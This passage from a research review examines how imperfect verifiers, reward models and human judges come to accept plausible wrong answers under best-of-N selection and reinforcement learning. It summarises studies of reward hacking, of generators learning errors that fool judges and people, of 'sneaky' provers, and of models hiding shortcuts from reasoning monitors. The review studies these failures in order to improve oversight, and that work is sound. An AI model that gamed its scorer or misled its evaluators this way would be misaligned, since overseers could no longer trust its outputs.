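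*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found no clear effect of rewording on judges' accuracy. The judges read logs of an AI agent playing a text game, each with one faulty step, and were asked to identify that step. When another model had reworded the agent's reasoning at that step, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose by 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −2.2 to +4.9) and Claude Sonnet 5's by 0.4. People checked 60 of the rewordings and found that 56 kept the meaning exactly.

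These judges already knew the log contained an error, so the experiment tested whether they could find it, not whether they would have accepted it. The reworded text may also have been as predictable as the original, since Xu and Gao were testing whether judges relied on telltale phrases and had no reason to make the text harder to predict.

### Fluent reasoning

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) did count false acceptances, but they changed more than the wording. They had judges assess Qwen3-8B's answers to factual questions, first from the answer alone and then with the reasoning that led to it. Only 23% of the answers were right. The rates below, and the d′ and c calculated from them, are derived from their reported summary scores.

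| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% | 1.0 → 0.7 | −0.5 → −1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% | 1.5 → 1.4 | −0.6 → 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% | 1.9 → 1.6 | −0.4 → +0.6 |

When Qwen3-8B judged its own answers, seeing the reasoning made it accept most of the wrong ones. The two stronger judges accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw the reasoning, but they also rejected many more right ones, and their d′ did not rise. They therefore seem to have become stricter rather than better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though Tu and colleagues take the drop in accepted wrong answers as a sign that strong judges can use the reasoning to find errors. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning instead, every judge became more likely to accept wrong answers.

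Tu and colleagues then tried to separate fluency from accuracy by inserting true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning. Nearly all the judges became more likely to reject the answer, and more so when the inserted facts were false. Tu and colleagues describe the irrelevant facts as disrupting fluency. These facts probably do make the text harder to predict, but they also make the argument worse, so even a judge that ignored fluency could reasonably trust it less.

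## How picking the highest-scored answer brings out convincing errors

A verifier that rarely misjudges a single answer may still often be wrong about the answer it picks from a thousand. Picking the highest-scored answer changes which of the generator's mistakes reach the user, even though the generator and verifier stay the same.

### The share of accepted answers that are right

Suppose a generator answers a question correctly with probability p, and a verifier has a hit rate of t and a false acceptance rate of f. Of everything the generator writes, a share pt is right and passes, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and passes. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, is therefore:

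precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Take a generator that is right 30% of the time and a verifier with a hit rate of 90%. If f is 32%, as Zhou and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-72B with a weak generator, about 55% of the accepted answers are right. If f is 83%, as with a strong one, only about 32% are, which is hardly better than having no verifier. (In practice, the strong generator would also be right more often, so its accepted answers may still be better than the weak one's.)

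For a given p, precision depends only on the ratio of f to t, and so does Lu and colleagues' verifier gain.

Taking a majority vote among several judges raises precision only if it lowers the acceptance rate of wrong answers relative to that of right ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) tested this with eight judges marking answers by Llama-3.1-70B. On MATH-500, a majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges accepted 95.5% of right answers, up from 93.1% with one call, but also 53.4% of wrong ones, up from 50.7%. Acceptance of wrong answers rose proportionally more, so the extra calls didn't raise precision. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, voting cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and slightly raised that of right ones.

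### Retrying until something passes

A developer can also have the generator keep trying until the verifier accepts an answer. If s is the chance that the verifier accepts any one attempt, Iyengar's formula gives the chance of ending up with a right answer within N attempts:

P(right) = precision × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

With the 32% false acceptance rate above, the chance of returning a right answer is 27% for one attempt, slightly worse than with no verifier, because the verifier rejects some right answers. The chance rises to 51% for four attempts and 55% for ten, and barely rises after that. Ten answers would include at least one right one 97% of the time, so by then the verifier's false acceptances limit the result, not the generator's ability.

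Retrying does the most harm on hard problems. With the same verifier, 96% of accepted answers are right on a problem the generator solves 90% of the time, but only 5% are right on one it solves 2% of the time. When the generator makes only one attempt at the hard problem, the verifier rejects it about two-thirds of the time and the user gets no answer. Retrying until the verifier accepts gives the user an answer, but that answer is wrong 95% of the time.

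Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this with programs in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. As the verifier, they used the original tests from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and they used a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were right. In their simple model of the results for Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of the problems are easy, and the generator solves them 87% of the time. The rest are hard, and it solves them 13% of the time. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The table, calculated from these figures, shows the outcomes of each attempt as a share of all problems.

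| Attempt | Accepts a right program | Accepts a wrong program | Share of accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 16% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% | 42% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 58% |

The generator passes the tests on most easy problems at the first attempt, so later attempts are mostly at hard ones. With unlimited attempts, it produces a right program for 72% of the problems and a wrong one for the other 28%. The best number of attempts is two if a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, and one if it does four times as much harm. In Stroebl and colleagues' experiments with real samples, the best number of attempts at the four-to-one ratio was five or fewer for all four models tested.

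They also found that some weak models could never match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however often they retried, because even their programs that passed the tests were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts. This limit depends on the tests as well as the model, and most of the effect came from coding problems with poor tests.

Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models produce more false positives, whereas Iyengar found that the same tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. The results are compatible because Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass. If Vicuna-7B were right 5% of the time and GPT-4o 85%, about 22% of Vicuna-7B's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 5% of GPT-4o's.

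When the verifier gives scores, a stricter threshold for strong generators may solve part of the problem. Iyengar compared wrong answers by Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B under 19 reward models. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's errors passed more often with 16 of the 19. When each generator had its own threshold, set so that 90% of its right answers passed, the larger model's errors passed more often with only nine. The reward models therefore seem to have scored the larger model's answers higher whether they were right or wrong, a possibility that Zhou and colleagues' results left open. However, Iyengar compared only two generators, both from the same family.

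### When the highest score wins

The usual kind of filtering is best-of-N selection, which returns the highest-scored of N answers and needs no threshold. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare the result to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who has overestimated the item's value.

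Suppose 30% of a generator's answers are right and one in 1,000 is a lure, a wrong answer that the scorer ranks above every right answer. The scorer ranks all other wrong answers below the right ones.

| N | A lure appears and wins | The chosen answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 30% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 76% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 98% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 37% |

Lures have more chances to appear at N = 1,000 than at N = 16, though they are no more convincing, and a single lure is enough to make the highest-scored answer wrong. A standard test of the scorer would barely reveal this problem, because the scorer would prefer the right answer in more than 99.8% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

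Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use a formula that shows which part of the scoring matters. Arrange all the answers a generator might give to a question by score, from u = 0 for the lowest to u = 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the chance that an answer at position u is right. Then:

accuracy of best-of-N = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du

The weight N × u^(N−1) concentrates near u = 1 as N grows. At N = 64, the selected answer falls in the top 1% of scores nearly half the time. Accuracy can fall as N increases only if Q falls somewhere, so that some higher-scored answers are right less often than lower-scored ones.

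The choice of answer depends on the order of the scores, not their sizes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a scorer that rates every answer too highly by the same amount. Its scores are all wrong, but it picks the same answers as a perfect scorer.

### The curves from 2022

Overoptimisation means selecting so hard for a high score that true quality falls. Measuring it takes many quality ratings, which are expensive to get from people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" scorer, in place of human raters. It labelled the better answer in each of 90,000 training pairs. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" scorers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then picked answers with a proxy and rated the winners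 with the gold scorer.

They measured how hard they were selecting by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the distribution of chosen answers has moved from the generator's own. For best-of-N it is:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

This is 0 at N = 1, about 1.8 at N = 16, 5.9 at N = 1,000 and 10 at N = 60,000. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gain in gold score followed:

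gain = d × (α − βd)

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first and β how strongly selection then lowers it. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β 0.25, for example, the gain would peak at 1.0 when N is about 150 and fall to 0.66 by N = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then confirmed it in an experiment with N up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data generally helped.

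The gold scorer was itself a model, so these curves show where a small model's scores diverge from a larger one's, not how often the chosen answers were factually wrong.

### Noisy scores and unfamiliar answers

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues used a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that divides the ways this happens into four kinds.

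Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the scores. Suppose a score is an answer's quality plus independent noise, both with bell-shaped distributions. Then, on average:

gain in quality = gain in score × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)]

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores two points above average is only one point better than average. Stricter selection still improves quality, but only half as much as it raises the scores.

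Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection finds answers unlike those the scorer learned from. If longer answers were always better in the scorer's training data, it may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when they are far too long. Selecting more strongly for high scores can then make the chosen answers worse.

In causal Goodhart, the scorer relies on a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, length might correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long, in which case picking long answers doesn't make them informative. Adversarial Goodhart requires a generator that manipulates the scorer, and Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do that.

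They attributed the fall in their curves mainly to extremal Goodhart, since bell-shaped noise would only have slowed the rise. But Gui and colleagues showed that other kinds of noise can also produce a fall, assuming that quality has a maximum and that the noise is independent of quality. With bell-shaped noise, quality keeps rising towards the maximum as N grows. With Laplace noise, which has more extreme values, it levels off. With heavy-tailed noise, where huge errors are even more common, it eventually returns to the generator's average, because an extreme score is then a sign of an extreme error and almost no evidence of quality. If bad answers instead get noisier scores than good ones, even bell-shaped noise can make the chosen answer worse than one picked at random.

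A falling curve therefore doesn't prove that the scorer was given unfamiliar answers. Using several scorers on the same answers would help separate the explanations, because averaging their scores reduces independent noise but not shared errors. Iyengar's eight judges shared many errors on MATH-500, where a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six judges. If each judge had independently accepted about half of the wrong answers, only around 15% would have been accepted by six or more.

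### How often more selection makes things worse

The rise and fall also occurs with answers that are definitely right or wrong. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, used a reward model to choose answers to grade-school mathematics problems, and accuracy rose with N and then fell. They also proved that, in the worst case, best-of-N gets worse past a critical N even if the scorer's average squared error is small. A small average error can include a few large errors, and these might all be among the highest-scored answers.

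Khalaf and colleagues say that quality inevitably rises and then falls under a broad class of selection methods, though their theorem also allows it to rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. The theorem allows at most one turning point, but Gui and colleagues found that the quality curve can have as many turning points as Q has.

In real data, Gui and colleagues found few failures. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each question. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, all on the programming problems in MBPP+, the top-scoring eighth of the answers was correct less often than the average answer. With one of these reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked when it picked from two answers (N = 2) and was 5.9 percentage points lower by N = 32. With three others, accuracy was highest without any selection, and picking from 32 answers lowered it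 by between 8 and 17 points. One of those three was Nemotron-340B, so size alone does not prevent this failure.

They also had four reward models score 256 answers to each problem in two sets of mathematics questions. When the models were given both the question and the answer, the accuracy of the highest-scored answers showed no clear decline as the number of candidates, N, grew. When Tulu-3 8B was given only the answers to MATH-500 problems, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and fell by 6 points by N = 256. There was no clear decline when they hid the question's content but kept the usual message format. The unfamiliar format may therefore have caused the failure, which would make it a case of extremal Goodhart.

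These experiments could easily have missed rare lures. If a lure appears once in 1,000 answers, a pool of 32 will usually not include it. Gui and colleagues emphasise that no pool can rule out a decline when N is larger than the pool.

The 2022 work left open how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold scorer, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and N up to 8,192. They propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly as:

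√min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data, and K is the largest KL divergence the developer allows. Once K passes about log M, stronger selection brings no further gain and risks a decline. The peak gains in the experiments rose with √log M much as predicted, although log M fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy. Under either formula, the peak gain grows slowly with more data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%. More data therefore moves the peak, but a developer can't expect it to make unlimited selection safe.

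### When selection still helps

One reply is that selection works well if lures are rare or the scores are reliable among the highest-scored answers. Both conditions can be made precise.

If lures make up a share δ of the generator's answers to a question, the chance that at least one appears among N answers is 1 − (1 − δ)^N, which is at most Nδ. If one answer in 1,000 is a lure and N = 16, lures can reduce accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Lures are a minor problem as long as N is much smaller than 1/δ.

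For larger N, the scores have to be reliable at the very top. An extra sample helps if, when it becomes the new winner, it is right more often than the answer it replaces. This is certain if Q never falls, and Q never falls if the scores match the true chance of being right among the answers to each question. Matching it only on average over many questions is not enough, because the scorer may just be recognising which questions are easy, which is also why pooled precision can mislead. On a set of software problems, Iyengar found that a verifier gave higher average scores on the easier ones, and that pooling the problems made it look better at telling right answers from wrong than it was within a single problem.

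Ordinary tests of a scorer, such as ranking accuracy, can still be informative. Gui and colleagues found that ranking accuracy predicted which real combinations would benefit from a smaller N about as well as their measure of the top scores did, even though a scorer can in theory rank almost every pair correctly and still fail on the highest-scored answers.

A scorer that does well on one task may, however, do poorly on another. Iyengar scored answers with Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers, and took the highest-scored one. On MATH-500, this answer was right 86% to 93% of the time as N went from 4 to 64, compared with about 81% for answers that the judges accepted. On GPQA, it was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single call to a judge.

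## How training against a verifier produces convincing errors

Training against a verifier can turn a rare lure into the generator's usual answer, whereas best-of-N selection returns that lure only if the generator happens to write it.

### Sample, score, adjust, repeat

In reinforcement learning with a verifier, the generator writes a group of answers to a question, the verifier scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the generator's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This cycle often repeats for hundreds of steps.

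A popular algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares each answer with the others in its group. Gupta and Joshi give the formula, which comes to:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose the generator writes eight answers and the verifier accepts three, two right answers and a lure. Each accepted answer has an advantage of about +1.3 and each rejected one about −0.8. The lure gets the same boost as the right answers because the algorithm uses only the scores. On a harder question, where the lure is the only answer that passes, its advantage is about +2.6. Lures therefore gain most on questions that the generator can't yet answer. If all eight answers pass, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from the question.

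The generator uses the same weights to answer every question, so an adjustment made on one question also affects its answers to others. It tends to learn a way of answering, such as skipping a difficult step, rather than one particular wrong answer.

### What the generator ends up writing

If training only maximised the score, a fully trained generator would always give the highest-scoring answer, however rarely it had written that answer before. Developers therefore often include a penalty for drifting away from the original generator, and maximise:

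average score − β × KL

KL is the divergence between the new generator's answers and the original's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The generator that does best on this objective writes answer y with probability:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Here π₀(y) is the original probability of the answer and r(y) is its score. The sign ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to 1.

The formula follows from asking when it stops being worthwhile to move probability from one answer to another. Adding a little probability to answer y improves the objective in proportion to r(y) − β × log(π(y)/π₀(y)), apart from a constant that is the same for every answer. At the optimum this quantity must be equal for all answers. Setting it equal for answers a and b gives their odds:

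π*(a)/π*(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

Suppose a generator answers a question correctly 30% of the time, writes a certain lure 0.1% of the time, and otherwise gives obviously wrong answers. The verifier scores the lure 1.0, the right answer 0.9 and the others 0.2. The odds of the lure to the right answer start at 1 to 300, and training multiplies them by exp(0.1/β). If β is 0.02, the factor is 148 and the odds become about 1 to 2. If β is 0.01, the factor is about 22,000 and the odds become 73 to 1.

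| Drift penalty (β) | Right answer | Lure | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 0.1% | 69.9% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 0.3% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 0.02 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 99% | 0% |

As the penalty weakens, accuracy rises and then falls, as in the overoptimisation curves for best-of-N. Training first removes the obvious errors, which the verifier identifies well. The lure's slightly higher score (1.0, against 0.9 for the correct answer) decides the outcome only when the penalty is weak. Best-of-N would need about 4,300 samples to select the lure 99% of the time, whereas the trained generator writes it on the first attempt.

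Real training usually stops short of this optimum, and it can't reinforce an answer that the generator never samples. If the generator samples answers in groups of eight, a lure with a probability of 0.1% turns up in about one group out of 125. A type of lure that gets past the verifier on many questions will turn up much sooner.

A generator can learn to produce convincing errors without any intent to deceive, a model of the verifier, or information about which answers are wrong. Lures become more common because the verifier accepts them and training rewards accepted answers. Penalties can have a similar effect, since a model that loses reward for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning may learn to take them without mentioning them.

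### Random mistakes and repeatable ones

A verifier that makes its mistakes at random mostly just slows training down. On average, a right answer then earns the hit rate and a wrong one earns the false acceptance rate. The difference between them is the strength of the signal:

J = hit rate − false acceptance rate

The language-model verifier on MATH-500, with rates of 84% and 34%, has a J of 0.50, half that of a perfect verifier. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% when the rewards were accurate. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, so tolerance for reversed rewards depends on the model.

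Lures follow a pattern that the generator can learn, because the verifier repeatedly accepts the same kind of wrong answer. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where they knew every right answer and could choose the verifier's faults. One faulty verifier accepted any answer close enough to the right one, so near misses became lures.

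By about step 50, this verifier was accepting nearly all of the generator's wrong answers. Its rule had not changed, but the generator's mistakes had become near misses. Almost every answer earned the full reward, so the generator had little left to learn from, and accuracy levelled off below what the same models reached with an accurate verifier. The lost accuracy is a clearer sign of harm than the rise in false acceptances, some of which would probably have happened anyway, because a generator that gets better at arithmetic makes smaller mistakes.

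The pattern of the verifier's mistakes mattered more than their number. Accuracy could collapse when the verifier accepted near misses unevenly around the right answer, but it only plateaued when the verifier accepted them evenly, although the even version accepted more wrong answers. A likely reason is that a generator passes most reliably by producing answers near the middle of the accepted range, which is the right answer when the range is even.

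Egashira and colleagues also gave some verifiers an artificial weakness for a particular word. According to Gupta and Joshi, the generator did not learn to exploit such a weakness when it worked only half the time. The formula for the advantage suggests why. An answer becomes more likely only if it passes more often than the average answer in its group. A lure that passes half the time therefore becomes less common if the generator's answers pass 80% of the time, but more common if they pass 20% of the time. Training should thus remove weak lures on questions the generator can mostly answer and spread them on questions it mostly can't.

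Training against a verifier with real weaknesses doesn't always make it accept more wrong answers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) identified the wrong programs that a widely used set of programming tests accepts, then trained a model on those tests. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the weak tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but made almost no difference to accuracy on new problems, and false acceptances did not increase over 800 steps.

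### False credit for almost meeting a requirement

Open-ended answers about medicine or science rarely match a single reference answer, so developers may give the verifier a list of requirements and reward the model for each one its answer meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier. As an independent check, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the same answers against the same requirements.

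Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the requirements the verifier had just begun to credit. They counted a new credit as false if all three checking models rejected it.

| Subject | Verifier used in training | New credits that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 39% → 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 63% → 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19–28%, no upward trend |

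The percentages could have risen even if the generator was producing false credits at a constant rate, because genuine new credits become rarer once it has made the easy improvements. But results on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations, suggest real harm. The generator trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked there at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end. GPT-4o-mini's own score did not reveal this decline, since it kept rising until the end of training or very near it.

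Many of the false credits were for lures. In about a third of the 53,447 cases, the answer met only one part of a two-part requirement. In another fifth, the answer was on topic but did not make the required claim. A verifier that judges by overall resemblance would make both mistakes.

The mix of mistakes hardly changed during training and was much the same for both verifiers, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that training produced more of the same kinds of error rather than new kinds. This is evidence that training made lures more common, but it doesn't show whether individual lures also became more convincing.

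Training on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier made the generator's answers less factually correct. The verifier mostly applied its list of requirements correctly, but the list was flawed. About 90% of its weight was for including something, so the generator raised its score by writing longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were wrong. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points and factual correctness fell by 0.85. The checking models chose the trained generator's answers on 86% of prompts when they judged by the list, but chose the original model's answers on 78% without it.

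The checking models may also share weaknesses with the verifier. Gupta and Joshi describe a 2026 study of judges that reason before giving a verdict. In that study, the generator learned to write answers that fooled both the judge it was trained against and the independent judge. Checking answers with independent language models can therefore miss some of the errors that training produces.

### Lures and broken scorers

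Some answers earn a high score without looking right to anyone. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared several verifiers, all given the reference answer, in training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems. One used only fixed rules to compare answers. The others applied the rules first, then asked a small language model to reconsider each answer the rules had rejected. At regular points in training, GPT-4o graded answers to 1,000 training questions as an independent check. The accuracies below are averages over six sets of problems, taken from the best point in each run.

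| Verifier used in training | Accuracy | Did its score separate from GPT-4o's? |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0% | – |
| Rules only | 55.0% | No |
| Rules, then an off-the-shelf model | 57.3% | No |
| Rules, then the same model after extra training as a verifier | 55.6% | Yes, after about 450 steps |

The extra training had made the small model better at judging ordinary answers. Among answers that the rules had rejected, its precision rose from 68% to 73% and the share of correct answers it recovered from 49% to 62%. Yet it was the only one of these verifiers that the generator learned to exploit. After about 450 steps, the score it gave the generator's answers jumped, while the score GPT-4o gave them fell steeply. Most of the answers that fooled it made no attempt at the problem. Gupta and Joshi report that several other judge models also reward near-empty answers, and that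 training against such a judge can leave a generator writing little besides near-empty answers.

Such answers are not lures, because they don't resemble right answers in any way a person would recognise. Someone who falsely remembers hearing "sleep" does so after hearing a list of related words. A scorer that accepts an answer without any such resemblance is malfunctioning. The memory analogy therefore helps explain why a judge accepts a proof with one missing case, but not why it accepts no proof at all.

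The failures may have taken this form because the verifiers in this experiment had reference answers. A verifier that can compare a related wrong answer with the right one will rarely accept it, so the remaining ways to pass mostly exploit faults in the verifier.

Broken verifiers can do more damage in training than lures, but they are easier to notice. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, accuracy was about 86% with an accurate verifier. When the verifier accepted anything containing one particular word, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and with a different word it levelled off at 64%. A developer who reads a few answers will notice that a generator has stopped doing arithmetic, but may be deceived by a plausible wrong answer.

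Gupta and Joshi describe a generator trained against a scorer that graded individual steps. Rephrasing the generator's answers removed 43% of its gain in score. That part of the gain depended on wording, which may or may not also persuade a reader.

### Errors that people approve

The best test of whether training produces lures is whether people also accept more wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but the rewards came from stand-ins for human approval, not from the people who later judged the answers. The reading task used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. A program earned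 a reward if it passed the two simplest tests, because people checking programs mostly wrote a few simple tests.

The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge answers from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students had ten.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers that people approved | All verdicts that were mistaken |
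|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41% → 65% | 43% → 59% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 47% → 70% | 41% → 48% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 30% → 48% | 31% → 46% |

The models got hardly any better at the tasks. The researchers calculated how often people approved wrong answers using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. People put in no less effort after the training, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

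If about half the answers to these two-option questions were right, the 59% error rate means that people approved wrong answers more often than right ones. Making the criterion for approval more lenient or stricter can't produce that result, so the arguments must have made wrong answers look better than right ones.

The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. The original model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote, and were harder to read. Zhou and colleagues found that strong generators' errors also lacked obvious contradictions, but this model had become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

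In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in how the reading experiment trained its model. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to fewer than 500 for the generator. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models were given none of the story. The generator therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check whether it had, so training could reward little except persuasive argument.

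Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version using the whole story and a newer model, and let the generator reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they kept the newer model but cut the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as it had originally. The missing text therefore explains why the model didn't learn to answer correctly, but not why accuracy fell in the original set-up. They didn't have people judge the new answers, so they can't say whether the wrong ones had become more convincing.

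The original researchers defend the design in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text, and they point out that common training software also cuts long inputs short.

The measurements of people's verdicts are still valid, but they apply to training in which the truth had little influence on the reward. They are therefore a poor guide to ordinary training with human feedback and a better guide to verifiers that can't check what they are judging. The programming result is more reliable. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which might have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the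 effect. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, accuracy improved and people approved far fewer of the remaining errors.

### Solvers that train to be "sneaky"

Researchers can also deliberately reward a model for convincing errors, to find out what a verifier will accept. In a prover–verifier game, one model writes solutions and another judges them. Ideally, the verifier accepts every correct solution from a helpful prover (completeness) and rejects every wrong one from any prover of the same kind (soundness). *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that these two conditions are equivalent to a kind of equilibrium, in which the verifier commits to a strategy, the prover gives its best response, and neither could do better by changing. The proof assumes that a prover can be any function, which is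 not true of real models.

The researchers had models from the GPT-4 family solve grade-school mathematics problems. The verifier typically used about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. A single prover model played two roles, "helpful" and "sneaky", depending on its prompt. Both roles earned rewards for solutions that the verifier scored highly, but the helpful prover's solutions had to be right and the sneaky prover's had to be wrong. In each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on earlier solutions and then trained the prover against it.

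During the early rounds, the sneaky prover's wrong solutions came to score at least as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. At first, the wrong solutions often contained several obvious mistakes. In later rounds, they were mostly sound, with a small flaw such as an equation that didn't match the wording of the problem. People given 45 seconds per solution also judged the later ones less accurately, although this result comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed.

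These later solutions are clearly lures, but the prover was rewarded for wrong answers. In a second experiment, closer to ordinary training, the prover was assigned no role and its only reward was the verifier's score. In early rounds, its accuracy eventually fell below 20%, even though it was not rewarded for being wrong. With larger verifiers, it reached a higher accuracy before declining. People did not become significantly worse at judging these solutions from one round to the next, although this result also comes from a flawed pilot. The experiment shows that optimising the score alone produces errors that fool the verifier, but it does not show that those errors would fool people.

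When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily reproduce the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself, which would fit the evidence that models miss errors like their own.

In the same study, a prover trained without a verifier and rewarded only for correct final answers became very accurate, but its solutions became so hard to follow that people judged them less accurately and more slowly. A rise in people's errors after training may therefore reflect confusing answers as well as persuasive ones.

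### When training also raises accuracy

Training against an imperfect verifier often works. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, even fixed rules that rejected many right answers raised accuracy by 14 points. Adding an off-the-shelf model to recover some of those answers raised it by another 2.3 points. The added gain was 3.6 points on general science questions, where the rules rejected more than half of the right answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model-based verifier mattered most when the answers were hard to check. A developer who avoided model verifiers for fear of lures would give up these gains.

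The verifier still has to be good enough to improve the generator. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which judges that were at least 92% accurate improved the generator, while those at 81% or less made it worse. These figures are only a rough guide, since Huang and colleagues' generator exploited a verifier that was more accurate on ordinary answers than the one it did not exploit.

The generator's majority answer can serve as the verifier for a while. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a model earned a reward for matching its most common answer to each question, and its accuracy on problems from the AIME competition rose from 13% to 40%. At the start, the majority answer was right only 37% of the time, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because the wrong answers were scattered and most didn't match the majority, so they correctly earned no reward. That protection disappears as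 the answers become more alike. In a longer run from a different study, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in around 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

Convincing errors can increase even as accuracy rises. Suppose training raises a generator's accuracy from 41% to 57%, and the verifier's hit rate stays at 90%. If its false acceptance rate rises from 30% to 60%, wrong answers that the verifier accepts go from 18% to 26% of all answers. About two-thirds of the accepted answers are right before and after training, so a user who sees only accepted answers gets no benefit from the better generator. Measuring accuracy alone would make the training look like a clear success, so Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's hits and false acceptances on the generator's own answers, at both the start and the end of training.

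## What makes verifiers reject plausible wrong answers

A remedy for false acceptances is useful only if it makes the verifier reject more wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones. The best evidence is for giving the verifier a correct answer to compare with.

### A reference answer

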